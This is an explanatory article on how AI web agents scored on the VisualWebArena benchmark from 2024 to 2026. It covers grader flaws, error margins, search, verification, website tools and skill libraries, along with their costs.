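# Success rates of AI web agents on VisualWebArena, 2024 to 2026

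## What VisualWebArena tests and how the first agents scored

VisualWebArena is a set of 910 tasks that measure how well web agents can use websites when the job depends on seeing what is on the page. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released it in January 2024. A web agent is a program in which an AI model operates a browser step by step to carry out an instruction. The model that chooses the actions is called the base model, and the software that controls what the model sees and which actions it may take is called the harness. An agent's score is its success rate, the share of tasks that an automatic grader marks as fully completed. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reported the first experiments, in which the best agent scored 16.4% and people scored 88.7%.

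The benchmark grew out of WebArena, whose tasks an agent can mostly do from text alone.

### Sites and tasks

The tasks run on three websites that researchers host on their own machines so that the pages stay the same from one test to the next. There are 466 tasks in an online shop stocked with product data and photos from Amazon, 234 on a classifieds site with 65,955 listings collected from Craigslist over three weeks, and 210 on a Reddit-style forum with 31,464 posts. Some tasks span more than one site or need a fact from a local copy of Wikipedia.

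Six graduate students, all co-authors of the paper, wrote the tasks. They began with templates, such as a request for an item with some attribute in some price range, and filled in the blanks several ways. One resulting task is to find the cheapest red Toyota between $3,000 and $6,000. In 25.2% of the tasks, the instruction itself contains one or more pictures. Forty-six tasks are impossible, and the agent has to notice this, stop, and give the right reason.

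### From an instruction to a grade

One shopping task includes a photo of a man and the instruction "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." The harness sends both to the base model along with a view of the current page. The model replies with one of twelve actions, such as click, type, scroll or go back, the browser carries it out, and the harness sends back the new page. This repeats until the model issues a "stop" action or runs out of steps. To succeed, the agent has to recognise a green polo shirt, search the shop, choose a product that looks similar in its photo, add it to the wish list and stop.

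The grader then opens the wish-list page, finds the product photo and asks BLIP-2, an AI model that answers questions about images, whether the photo shows a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green. The grade is 1 if both answers are yes and 0 otherwise. VisualWebArena gives no partial credit, so an agent that finds the right shirt but puts it in the shopping cart by mistake gets the same 0 as an agent that never leaves the home page. Success means that the agent's final answer, or the final state of the site, passes the checks that the task's author wrote.

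The simplest of these checks require the answer to match a reference exactly, contain certain words, or avoid certain words. For the task of buying the cheapest red blanket, the grader opens the latest order and looks for the right product code and the word "Red". When the agent has to post a particular picture, the grader computes a structural similarity index, which measures how closely two images match, and requires it to exceed a threshold. For open-ended text, GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, compares the agent's answer with the reference and outputs "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", and only "correct" earns a score of 1.

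All of these checks can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. *AgentOccam* (2024), a paper on a text-based web agent, documents errors in WebArena's text checks, which VisualWebArena's closely follow. An exact-match check rejected "The phone number is 4125785000" because the reference held only the digits. The model judge sometimes rated a right answer "partially correct" because it had more detail than the reference, and the answer scored 0. Conversely, an agent that lists every price on a page will pass a check for the three correct prices unless the check also excludes the others. GPT-4-Turbo might also accept a vague excuse on an impossible task if it sounds close enough to the reference reason.

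BLIP-2 is probably the weaker of the two graders. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that versions built on the same language model, FlanT5-XL, scored about 63% on a general test of questions about images. The grader probably does better on wish lists, since a yes-or-no question about a clean product photo should be easier than much of that test. But it could well mistake a teal shirt for a green one or miss the collar on a real polo. Most of the first agents also received image captions written by BLIP-2, so if it wrongly described a shirt as a green polo, the same error could lead the agent to choose that shirt and the grader to accept it.

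It's hard to say how much these errors change the scores. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of the older benchmark's 812 tasks, offers a hint. It cut wrongly failed attempts by about 11% for the agent it tested. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out a separate problem: changes an agent makes during one task persist into the next and can distort later grades. For example, a green polo from an earlier attempt might still be on the wish list.

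### What the agents could see

The first experiments varied the input to the base model, and so they work as a rough test of what sight adds.

The text-only agents got each page as an accessibility tree, a structured text description made for assistive software such as screen readers. It lists the page's elements, each with its type, its label and an ID that the model can use in an action like "click". A product photo appears as an image with, at best, a short label, so the model can't detect that a sofa is striped unless the seller mentioned it in writing.

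A second group of agents received the same tree with text captions added, which BLIP-2 generated for each image on the page. A third group used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and received a screenshot in addition to the tree and captions. The strongest of these models was GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images.

The last setup replaced the tree with set-of-marks. Before each step, a script draws a numbered box around every clickable element in the screenshot. The model receives the marked screenshot and a text list of the numbered elements, and acts by naming a number. If it has found the right photo among twenty small ones, it can read the number off the picture instead of having to work out which line of the tree matches the photo. The idea came from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who found in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary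 Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* that numbered marks on parts of an image made GPT-4V much better at referring to those parts.

### The first scores

| Base model and input | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accessibility tree | 5.56% | 4.76% | 9.23% | 7.25% |
| GPT-4, tree and captions | 8.55% | 8.57% | 16.74% | 12.75% |
| GPT-4V, tree, captions and screenshot | 8.12% | 12.38% | 19.74% | 15.05% |
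| GPT-4V, set-of-marks and captions | 9.83% | 17.14% | 19.31% | 16.37% |
| People | 91.07% | 87.10% | 88.39% | 88.70% |

The four agents solved 66, 116, 137 and 149 of the 910 tasks. Captions brought the biggest single gain, though they leave out a lot. One task shows a city skyline and asks for that city's forum. BLIP-2's caption mentioned only a skyline with many tall buildings, which wasn't enough to identify the city. GPT-4V correctly identified it as Pittsburgh from the logos on two of the buildings.

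The text-only agent's 66 successes are a little surprising, because Koh and colleagues designed every task to require vision. Some were presumably good guesses. When asked for a post with a picture of a keyboard, the agent went to the most popular post in a forum about mechanical keyboards. That post had no keyboard in it, but this approach could plausibly work now and then.

Set-of-marks raised the number of completed tasks by ten on the forum and by four on the classifieds site, where many small images sit close together, but lowered it by two in the shop. These numbers come from the paper's results table, because its body text swaps the forum and classifieds figures.

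None of these aids helped weak base models much. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, went from 1.10% with the bare tree to 0.66% with captions. Google's Gemini-Pro rose from 2.20% to 3.85% with captions and 6.04% with screenshots, then fell to 5.71% with set-of-marks. With identical input (tree and captions), GPT-4 scored 12 percentage points higher than Llama-2-70B, a larger gap than the 9 points between the worst and best GPT-4 setups. Those 9 points can't be attributed entirely to better input, because GPT-4V and the text-only GPT-4 are related models that may differ in more than the ability to process images.

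Many failures had little to do with visual understanding. GPT-4V with set-of-marks put the correct banana-themed item in the cart and started to check out, then decided that the item didn't fit the request and stopped. On another task it gave up at the first step because the "add to cart" button was slightly below the visible part of the page. Agents also switched back and forth between two tabs until they ran out of steps. One agent, told to put South Korea's country code in front of a phone number, kept adding text to the field without deleting the existing text. GPT-4V with set-of-marks also did worse on longer tasks, solving 25.8% of those that take a person three actions or fewer and 10.5% of those that take ten or more.

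### The human baseline

The 88.7% comes from seven college students, who attempted 230 tasks, one per template. Their success rates on the three sites work out to 204 successes. Several of the students had helped write tasks. Koh and colleagues made sure no student got a task they had written, but these students still knew the sites and the style of the instructions better than a newcomer would, which probably raised the figure slightly.

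The students' mistakes were mostly lapses of attention or patience. Some misread the task or missed part of it; one put an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wish list. In shopping tasks, they often didn't look through every page before choosing the cheapest or best-reviewed product. When the task was to find one exact image on the forum, they tended to give up after five to ten minutes, assuming it couldn't be done. A program that doesn't tire could avoid most of these mistakes, so the students' 88.7% success rate shouldn't be read as a ceiling. Koh and colleagues expected that strong agents might exceed it.

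How precise is the number? For a score made of zeros and ones, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. The 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. With p = 0.887 and n = 230, that is about 4 points either way, so roughly 85% to 93%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and 230 is near the line. But the Wilson interval, an alternative that copes better with small samples, runs from 84% to 92%, which is hardly different. The bigger uncertainty is about the people. Seven students are not many, and if one of them was careless, that carelessness affected all of their tasks at once. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, describes noisy baselines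 from small human samples as a frequent problem in machine learning. None of this threatens the conclusion of early 2024, when the gap between people and the best agent was 72 points. It starts to matter once agents get close.

For GPT-4V with set-of-marks, the same formula with n = 910 gives a margin of about 2.4 points either way. That margin is too narrow because the formula treats all 910 tasks as independent, when many share a template. Whether an agent can sort listings by price and tell a red car from a blue one will probably determine whether it solves or fails most of the tasks built on that template. Several tasks from one template therefore provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. In two reading tests where many questions share a passage,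 the clustered standard error was 1.1 times and 3 times as large as the simple one.

The overall success rate alone is not enough to compute the correction for VisualWebArena, but the number of templates gives a rough idea of its size. Koh and colleagues report 314 templates. The README in the *VisualWebArena* code package implies 233, and Kerboua and colleagues also count 233, which fits much better with a human sample of 230 tasks at one per template. If all tasks from a template always succeeded or failed together, and the templates were of equal size, the benchmark would amount to 233 independent observations and the margin would be about 4.8 points. The real margin is likely between 2.4 and 4.8 points.

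By this standard, the 5.5-point gain from adding captions to text is solid, but the 1.3-point gain from adding set-of-marks to plain screenshots is not. Comparing two agents task by task gives a smaller margin of error than comparing their totals, because both tend to fail on the same hard tasks. But even if their results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference would still be about 2.4 points before allowing for shared templates.

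## Search agents and the rise from 16% to 34% in 2024

The agents in the first experiments made one attempt at each task, from the first page to the "stop" action. If an agent opened the wrong category early on, it often failed to find its way back. Search at run time addresses this by having the agent try several actions on the real site at each decision, score the pages they lead to, and return to the most promising one.

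In 2024, search helped raise the record score on VisualWebArena from GPT-4V's 16.4% to 33.7%, though a newer base model and a change to some task instructions also contributed. In May 2026, *PANDO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reported a higher score, 58.3%, for an agent that makes one rollout per task.

### The record before search

GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, scored 18.9% with set-of-marks. *VLM Agents Generate Their Own Memories* (Sarch, Jang and colleagues, June 2024) raised this to 23.4% by showing the model worked examples. The method, ICAL, starts from 92 rough attempts at VisualWebArena tasks, 30 by people and 62 by GPT-4V. A model removes the wasted steps from each attempt and adds notes on why the remaining steps matter. A person then watches the corrected version run and points out mistakes. For each new task, the harness adds the five most similar examples to the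 agent's prompt.

The examples came from the benchmark itself and included solutions to about a tenth of the test tasks. The agent solved 32.3% of those tasks and 22.3% of the rest, so 22.3% is the fairer figure.

### Best-first search, step by step

ICAL's record lasted less than two weeks. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, beat it in July with a method called best-first search. The agent keeps a queue of states, where a state is a page together with whatever the agent has typed or scrolled there. The search begins with the current state and repeats these steps:

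1. Take the state with the highest score from the queue and bring the browser to it.
2. Score it with the value function, which estimates from 0 to 1 how likely the state is to lead to success.
3. If this is the best score so far, remember the state.
4. Stop if the score reaches a set threshold or if the search has now scored 20 states (the budget).
5. Otherwise, unless the path is already five states long (the depth), ask the base model 20 times for the next action. Keep the five most frequent answers (the branching factor), add the states they lead to to the queue, and return to step 1.

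When the search stops, the agent goes to the best state it found and starts a new search from there. It can commit to at most five actions in total.

The value function is also a model. GPT-4o receives the instruction, recent screenshots, the actions so far and the page's address. It answers that the task is complete (1), incomplete but on track (0.5), or failing (0). Single answers vary a lot, so the harness collects 20 and averages them:

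v = (number of "complete" + 0.5 × number of "on track") / 20

Three answers of "complete", ten of "on track" and seven of "failing" give a score of 0.40.

The table shows a search where the task is to open the cheapest striped sofa on the classifieds site. The scores are invented, and each page has only two actions. A new state enters the queue with the score of the page it came from and gets its own score only when it leaves the queue, so the harness doesn't have to jump to every new state.

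| Page scored | Score | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Home page | 0.25 | Results for "striped sofa" (0.25), furniture category (0.25) |
| Results for "striped sofa" | 0.15 | Furniture category (0.25), first result (0.15), second page of results (0.15) |
| Furniture category | 0.40 | Furniture sorted by price (0.40), second page of furniture (0.40), the two result pages (0.15 each) |
| Furniture sorted by price | 0.50 | Cheapest striped sofa (0.50), next page (0.50), the three older states |
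| Cheapest striped sofa | 1.00 | Search stops |

The agent backtracked after the step in the second row. The site's search box had returned mostly rugs and lamps, so the value function scored that page 0.15. The furniture category, which the agent had not yet opened, had a higher score of 0.25, so the agent returned to the home page and opened it. An agent with a single rollout would probably have kept browsing the rugs.

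### What search added

On all 910 tasks, search raised the success rate of GPT-4o with set-of-marks from 18.9% to 26.4%, or from about 172 solved tasks to 240. Without search, the same agent scored only 19.8% even when it could take 30 actions instead of five. The 7.5-point gain from search is well outside the margin of error, but the 3-point lead over ICAL is about the size of that margin. Success rates rose most in relative terms, from 12.7% to 22.2%, on tasks that take a person four to nine actions.

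With search, Llama-3-70B, which read image captions instead of screenshots, rose from 7.6% to 16.7%. Some of that gain came from GPT-4o, which acted as the value function and could see the pages. With LLaVA, a weaker open model, as the value function, Llama-3-70B reached 13.5%.

Koh and colleagues also varied the search on a subset of 200 tasks, which were evidently easier than average. GPT-4o solved 24.5% of them without search, 32% with a budget of five states and 37% with a budget of 20. Better scoring mattered about as much as more searching. The full search reached 28.5% when each state's score came from one answer instead of 20. When the benchmark's own grader served as the value function, the agent reached 43.5%.

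So even with a perfect check for success, the agent failed on more than half of these tasks. Some were impossible within the limit of five actions, since the hardest tasks take a person ten or more. The grader also gives no credit for partial progress, so a value function that recognised both success and progress might have done better still.

The search was slow, partly because a budget of 20 can mean up to 20 times as many model calls. Going back to an earlier page also took time. The browser's "back" button can lose the scroll position and any text in a form, so the harness returned to the starting page and replayed every action on the path. In *EXACT*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024) timed the original software on 20 classifieds tasks and found that it took 33 minutes per task. They cut this to 10 minutes by processing page elements in parallel and storing the results for pages the agent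 had already visited. They also found that in 40% of those tasks, an element's number had changed when the agent returned to a page, so an action could go to the wrong element.

### ExACT: Monte Carlo search, reflection and debate

Yu and colleagues, at Columbia University and Microsoft, published their own search agent, ExACT, in October 2024. It replaced best-first search with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Best-first search always follows the highest score, so one overrated page can use up much of the budget. Monte Carlo tree search adds a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried. At each page it picks the action with the largest value of

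Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average score of the pages found through that action, P is the probability that the base model proposes it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all actions on that page.

For example, say the search has tried action A eight times, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6, and action B once, with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.4. A gets 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.7 and B gets 0.4 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1.0, so the search tries B next, although A has the higher average. When time runs out, the agent takes the action the search tried most often.

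ExACT also learns from one task to the next. After each task, the harness finds up to three actions for which the value function's estimate differed most from what the search later found. For each action, the base model describes the expected page, compares it with the page that appeared, and writes a short lesson. One lesson was that the classifieds site doesn't seem to have a colour filter. The harness stores the lessons and adds the two most relevant to the prompt in later tasks.

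The third change is to the value function. One model call generates reasons the current page is promising, another generates reasons it isn't, and a third uses both to produce the final judgment. This improved results on medium and hard tasks but slightly worsened them on easy ones, where the debate tended to produce objections about problems that didn't exist.

Yu and colleagues ran all the methods with GPT-4o in the same setup. The table shows averages over the three sites, weighted by number of tasks, and token use (the amount of text and image data the model processes) relative to the agent without search.

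| Method | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 21.9% | 1× |
| Best-first search | 29.3% | 4.9× |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 30.2% | 8.6× |
| The same with reflection | 32.5% | 7.5× |
| The same with reflection and debate | 33.7% | 9.3× |

Best-first search scores 29.3% here and 26.4% in its original paper, mainly because the tasks had changed. GPT-4o often found the right item but stopped on the results page, and the grader, which checks for the item's page, gave it a 0. Yu and colleagues considered those instructions ambiguous, so they added a sentence to 127 of them telling the agent to finish on the item's page and return its link. In a sample of 75 classifieds tasks, this change alone raised GPT-4o's success rate without search from 14.7% to 27.3%.

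About 4 of the 7 points gained between 26.4% and 33.7% came from the method, which used nearly twice as many tokens as best-first search. The other 3 or so came from the new wording and the repaired browser software. GPT-4o itself caused most of the remaining errors. For instance, it misidentified which product was in a given row and column, or treated the cheapest item on the page as the cheapest on the site.

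Yu and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-4o to search without search software by training it on records of past searches, including dead ends. On the classifieds tasks, with text input only, the trained model scored 27.8%, compared with 22.2% before training and 32.1% with full search. But it solved 80% of the tasks in its training data and only 18.6% of the others, so it may have learned those tasks more than how to search.

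### WebDreamer: imagining the outcome

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2024) introduced WebDreamer, which avoids most of this overhead by predicting the results of actions instead of trying each one. The base model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o then serves as a world model, meaning a model that predicts the effects of actions, and writes a short description of how each remaining action would change the page. A scoring call rates each predicted result as complete, on track or incorrect, and the agent carries out only the action with the best average score.

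On a subset of 233 tasks, WebDreamer scored 23.6%, against 17.6% for GPT-4o choosing actions directly and 26.2% for best-first search. The gap between WebDreamer and best-first search is about six tasks, too few to establish which is better. But WebDreamer was much faster than best-first search. A shopping task took 88 seconds with no planning, 179 with WebDreamer and 786 with best-first search.

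Agents did best when they imagined only one step ahead. In tests on live websites, looking two or three steps ahead reduced the benefit, because the model added convenient buttons to the pages it imagined. Every plan then looked fairly good, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones. *WebWorld* (2026) also reports limited gains from searching through imagined pages and recommends using world models mainly to produce training data.

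### Purchases and posts

Irreversible actions are the hardest case for search. Suppose an agent on a live shopping site has to buy the cheapest red blanket and has reached the checkout, where its candidate actions are "place order" and "edit cart". Best-first search has to press "place order" to see and score the next page. If the value function then gives that page a low score because the blanket is maroon, the agent can return to the cart, but the shop has already charged the card. If the agent later revisits a page beyond the checkout, the harness replays the whole path and may order a second blanket. A public post raises the same problem, since people may read it before the agent deletes it. VisualWebArena uses private copies of websites, so these mistakes do no harm there.

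WebDreamer would predict the confirmation page instead of buying a blanket to see it. That makes it usable on live sites, where Gu and colleagues considered tree search infeasible. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of real websites, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 26% to 37%. But the agent can still place a real order by mistake, because a predicted page can't show that the shop's photo was misleading.

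Koh and colleagues suggested a classifier that blocks risky actions during search. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *WebOperator*. Their agent treats most button clicks as risky, except those with labels such as "search" or "back", and puts them off in favour of safer actions. After a risky click, it checks whether the browser sent the site a request of a kind that usually changes data. If so, the agent discards every earlier state and starts a new search from the current page. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to change anything, so the agent is often more cautious than it needs to be. The check after the click stops the agent from relying on an outdated cart, but it doesn't cancel an order that the click has already placed.

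Dihan and colleagues also found that adding plain tree search to an already improved GPT-4o agent lowered its success rate on 155 WebArena tasks from 54.8% to 51.6%, a loss of five tasks. Handling risky actions didn't recover the loss by itself. The rate rose to 60% only after they also changed how the agent chose among actions and had it test backtracking in a separate browser tab.

Few methods can undo an agent's outside effects, such as payments. *WebRollback* (2025) lets an agent return to an earlier web address, which restores the page but does not refund a purchase. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and fewer still could reverse something like a payment. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on live sites, avoids the problem by blocking the final request before it reaches the shop. This makes the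 test safe, but it can't help an agent that has to complete a purchase.

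## Verifiers, website tools and stored skills in 2025 and 2026

Three systems raised the record score from 33.7% to 58.3% by May 2026. One uses extra computation to check the work before the agent stops, another to prepare tools for each website in advance, and the third to save skills from one task for the next. Search agents instead use it to try several actions at each decision. Much of the rise came from newer base models, which all three systems use.

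### Self-grounded verification

A verifier is a model call that judges whether an agent's attempt has achieved the task. If the verdict is no, the harness passes the verifier's comments to the agent, which carries on. This is meant to help agents that stop too early, which could often finish the task if told what was missing.

Models used as verifiers approve too many failed attempts. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a verifier on VisualWebArena. It approved 90% of the successful attempts but recognised only 47% of the failed ones as failures. Taking the majority of eight answers raised the second figure only to 48%, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time. GPT-5, a stronger model from OpenAI, recognised 71% of the failures.

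In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched, put the first result in the cart and stopped. It hadn't compared any prices or checked out, but the verifier rated the attempt a success.

Self-grounded verification splits the judgment into two calls:

1. The model gets only the instruction and the first screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task. For the deodorant, the description included sorting by price, checking the packaging and going through the checkout.
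2. The model gets this description together with the whole attempt, and answers "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" lets the agent stop.

This time the verifier flagged that the agent had not sorted by price or checked the packaging. The method needs two separate calls. A single prompt asking for both the description and the verdict raised the share of correct verdicts only from 65% to 66%, while two calls raised it to 76%. Andrade and colleagues think a model that can already see the attempt writes a description to fit it.

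Their control experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout, as both agent and verifier.

| Setup | Success rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45% | 1× |
| With an ordinary verifier | 46% | 1.5× |
| With self-grounded verification | 54% | 2.2× |

Almost all of the gain came from the two-step judgment, and very little from having a verifier at all. Feedback turned failure into success on about 10% of tasks and success into failure on 0.8%, where the verifier rejected a good attempt and the agent then failed. In one case, the instruction allowed an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the verifier required the cheapest across both states, and the agent ran out of steps.

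The agent scored 58% in the shop, 56% on the classifieds site and 43% on the forum. (These figures follow the paper's appendix, because its main table mislabels the site columns.)

The 54% also depends on repairs to the benchmark. Andrade and colleagues clarified some instructions, corrected wrong reference answers, made dropdown menus clickable and fixed errors in the graders. These repairs raised the plain agent's score from 41% to 47% and the score of the agent with self-grounded verification from 48% to 54%. The method added about 6 or 7 points with or without the repairs. On a separate set of human-labelled attempts, the original graders accepted only 58% of the successful ones, while the repaired graders accepted 92%, which suggests that many older scores are too low.

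### WALT: tools made in advance

In *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an agent explores each website before the first task and turns functions such as searching, filtering and posting into tools, each of which it can then use as a single action.

Suppose the task is to find the cheapest blue kayak. An ordinary agent needs a model call for each step, such as finding the search box, typing, choosing a category and opening the sorting menu. WALT's agent calls a search tool with the words "blue kayak", the category "Boats" and the sort order "price". The tool opens a web address that contains all three settings, and the agent only has to look through the photos for the first blue kayak.

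To make a tool, the agent performs the function on the site while the harness records it. A second agent turns the recording into a script, replacing clicks with a direct web address where the site allows it. The harness then tries the script on test inputs, sends any failures back for repair, and keeps only scripts that pass as tools. The classifieds site ended up with nine tools, and the agent used the site's search tool 262 times in 234 tasks.

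With GPT-5 as planner and the smaller GPT-5-mini operating the browser, WALT scored 52.9% on all 910 tasks. The most detailed controls cover only the classifieds site:

| Model operating the browser | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Each of these gains is between four and nine tasks. None is convincing alone, but all three are in the same direction. The tools also cut GPT-5-mini's average number of steps from 8.9 to 6.5. Adding a better page reader and a separate verifier brought the score to 64.1%. Tools based on the researchers' own demonstrations brought it to 66.0% without those two additions, so the automatic exploration probably missed something useful.

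The agent can still fail a task when a tool is missing. In one task, it had to find the most expensive boat pictured on water, give it five stars and leave a comment. It handled the search and the photos but couldn't reliably submit the rating.

### PANDO: skills learned during the test

PANDO builds a library of skills while it works through the 910 tasks in shuffled order, and it needs no exploration phase. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 plans each task and checks progress, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chooses the actions.

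The library contains rules and routines. A rule interrupts a known mistake. For example, if the agent has clicked the same element twice without changing the page, the harness prompts it to try something else. A routine is a short program for a common job, such as sorting listings. PANDO started with 14 rules and 12 routines and added 47 more routines during the test.

Li and colleagues trace how PANDO created and reused one of these routines. Task 74 was to find the cheapest electric guitar under $500. No stored routine matched, so GPT-5.2 completed the task in four actions, and PANDO saved the sorting as a routine. The routine can also find the highest price, because only the direction of the sort changes. When task 118 asked for the most expensive motorcycle, the words "most expensive" triggered the routine, and the agent needed one routine call and two ordinary actions instead of six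 actions. PANDO drops a routine that has been used at least three times and has failed in more than half of those uses. It dropped 15 of the 47 routines.

| Tasks | Success rate | Tokens per task | Tasks that used a stored skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 50.5% | 143,000 | 18.2% |
| 101–300 | 56.8% | 124,000 | 33.6% |
| 301–600 | 59.2% | 112,000 | 47.1% |
| 601–910 | 61.0% | 103,000 | 58.4% |

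PANDO's 10.5-point rise looks like learning, though the success rates alone don't prove it. The first group has only 100 tasks, so the margin of error on the rise is about 11 points. The early tasks may also have been slightly harder. The agent with self-grounded verification, which carries nothing over between tasks, scored 51.2% on the same first 100 tasks and about 54% on the rest, while PANDO went from 50.5% to about 59%. So perhaps a third of PANDO's improvement is unrelated to its library.

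It is unclear whether PANDO learns from the benchmark's own grader. Li and colleagues say the evidence it learns from comes from Opus 4.6, which compares the page before and after every third action, and after any error, to judge whether the agent has made progress. But they don't say outright that the learning step has no access to the grader's verdict. Such access could raise the success rate substantially. When Andrade and colleagues let their agent retry tasks, three rounds of the grader's verdicts raised its success rate by up to 21 points, compared with about 10 for three rounds of self-grounded verification.

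Even if PANDO never uses the verdict, its 58.3% is an average over a period of learning on these particular sites, not the chance that a fresh agent completes a given task. Many tasks share a template, so a typical task has two or three others like it, and a routine saved from one can help with the rest. This score might matter more to someone who uses the same few websites every day. For an unfamiliar site, the 50.5% on the first 100 tasks is a better guide, though even that benefits from some learning and from six starting rules written for specific sites. The order of the tasks matters little, since a second shuffle gave 57.9%.

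### What the agents cost and where PANDO fails

Scores usually leave out part of the cost. Li and colleagues divide the average cost of a task into four parts:

cost per task = E / 910 + A + V + L

where E is the one-time cost of exploring the websites before the test, A is the cost of attempting the task, V is the cost of verification and L is the cost of learning. Search agents have a high A, self-grounded verification has a high V, and WALT moves much of its work into E.

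Li and colleagues put E for WALT at about 16 million tokens. That adds about 18,000 tokens per task over 910 tasks, which is small compared with the 294,000 that WALT used per task in their tests. With only 30 tasks, it would add more than 500,000 tokens to each.

PANDO averaged 115,000 tokens per task, while self-grounded verification averaged 275,000. These counts understate PANDO's relative cost because its tokens are more expensive. Li and colleagues use prices of $15 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

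Li and colleagues also examined 50 of PANDO's failures. In more than a third, the agent had matched the instruction to the wrong thing on the page. Nearly a fifth involved instructions they considered too vague. In most of the rest, the task needed a skill the library lacked, or a variation on a routine that PANDO couldn't work out. Endless repetition caused only 9% of the failures. By contrast, GPT-5.2 in a plain set-of-marks harness ended 39.5% of all its tasks by repeating one action five times with no effect.

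### Base model or harness

A good harness can greatly raise a small model's success rate. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) reached 48.7% with GLM-4-32B, an open-weight model, and an even smaller model that describes images. The harness divides each page into sections and summarizes each in one sentence. The model picks the relevant sections, reads only those in detail, and chooses its next action from a numbered list, which can include filling in a whole form as one action. The harness also clicks through each site in advance to map its pages and menus, but it resets the agent's memory after every task. On 165 WebArena tasks, GLM-4-32B scored 58.8% in this harness and 19.4% in a minimal one.

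For VisualWebArena, six comparisons help to separate the two influences. The first three change the base model and the others change the harness.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V to GPT-5.2, set-of-marks | 16.4% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain agent of Andrade and colleagues | 31% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5-mini, WALT's plain agent, classifieds only | 34.9% | 57.5% |
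| Adding self-grounded verification | 45% | 54% |
| Adding all of WALT's components, classifieds only | 57.5% | 64.1% |
| Adding all of PANDO's components, 300 tasks | 38.6% | 59.0% |

The set-of-marks comparison covers the longest period. GPT-4V scored 16.4%, GPT-4o scored 19.8%, and GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% with image captions from BLIP-2, which the 2024 agents used. GPT-5.2 reached 38.4% with captions from a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL. The 33.2% score is the fairer comparison with GPT-4V because the type of input is the same, although the runs are two years apart and may differ in their software and step limits.

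The comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash isolates the effect of the model better, because the harness and benchmark stay the same. WALT's comparison also keeps the harness and tasks fixed, but it covers one site and changes only the model that operates the browser.

Self-grounded verification and WALT leave the base model unchanged, but PANDO's full system adds Opus 4.6 alongside GPT-5.2. When Li and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner, the success rate on 300 tasks fell from 54.7% to 50.3%, so most of the 20-point gain probably comes from the harness. The rules and routines that PANDO starts with added 9.5 points, and the skills it learned during the test added 6.3. Progress checks and measures to save tokens account for the rest.

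PANDO had more room to improve because its baseline score was low. On the classifieds site, GPT-5.2 with set-of-marks scored 41.2%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini scored 57.5% in WALT's plain harness. Using a more capable model helps little if the agent keeps clicking a button that doesn't work.

Roughly half of the 42-point rise from 16.4% to 58.3% comes from the newer model and better captions, and half from PANDO's harness. Replacing GPT-4V with GPT-5.2 adds 17 points, or 22 with the better captions. The harness adds the other 20 or so, including whatever Opus 4.6 contributes.

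Web agents still seem to need visual input, even with better models. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 24.8% for GPT-5.2 with captions and 38.4% with marked screenshots. They also report 11.4% with text alone, only slightly above GPT-4's 7.25% in 2024, but that figure is doubtful because they list GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, as the version used for the text-only agent.

### Why the records are hard to compare

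| System | Base models | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grounded verification | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 43% | 58% | 54.0% |
| WALT | GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 64.1% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| PANDO | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 55.9% | 56.1% | 58.3% |

WALT held the record when it came out, because an earlier version of the paper on self-grounded verification had reported 50.2%. The current version reports 54.0%, which is 1.1 points, or ten tasks, above WALT's score. Each score has a margin of error of at least 3.2 points, so this is effectively a tie. The two scores also come from different test conditions. Self-grounded verification scored 48% on the unrepaired benchmark, while WALT had explored the sites beforehand and its agent could read a stored summary of the most similar past run.

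Li and colleagues ran WALT's public code with a Claude Sonnet model and got 45.2%, almost 8 points below the published score. The drop may be due to the change of model, updated software or less successful exploration.

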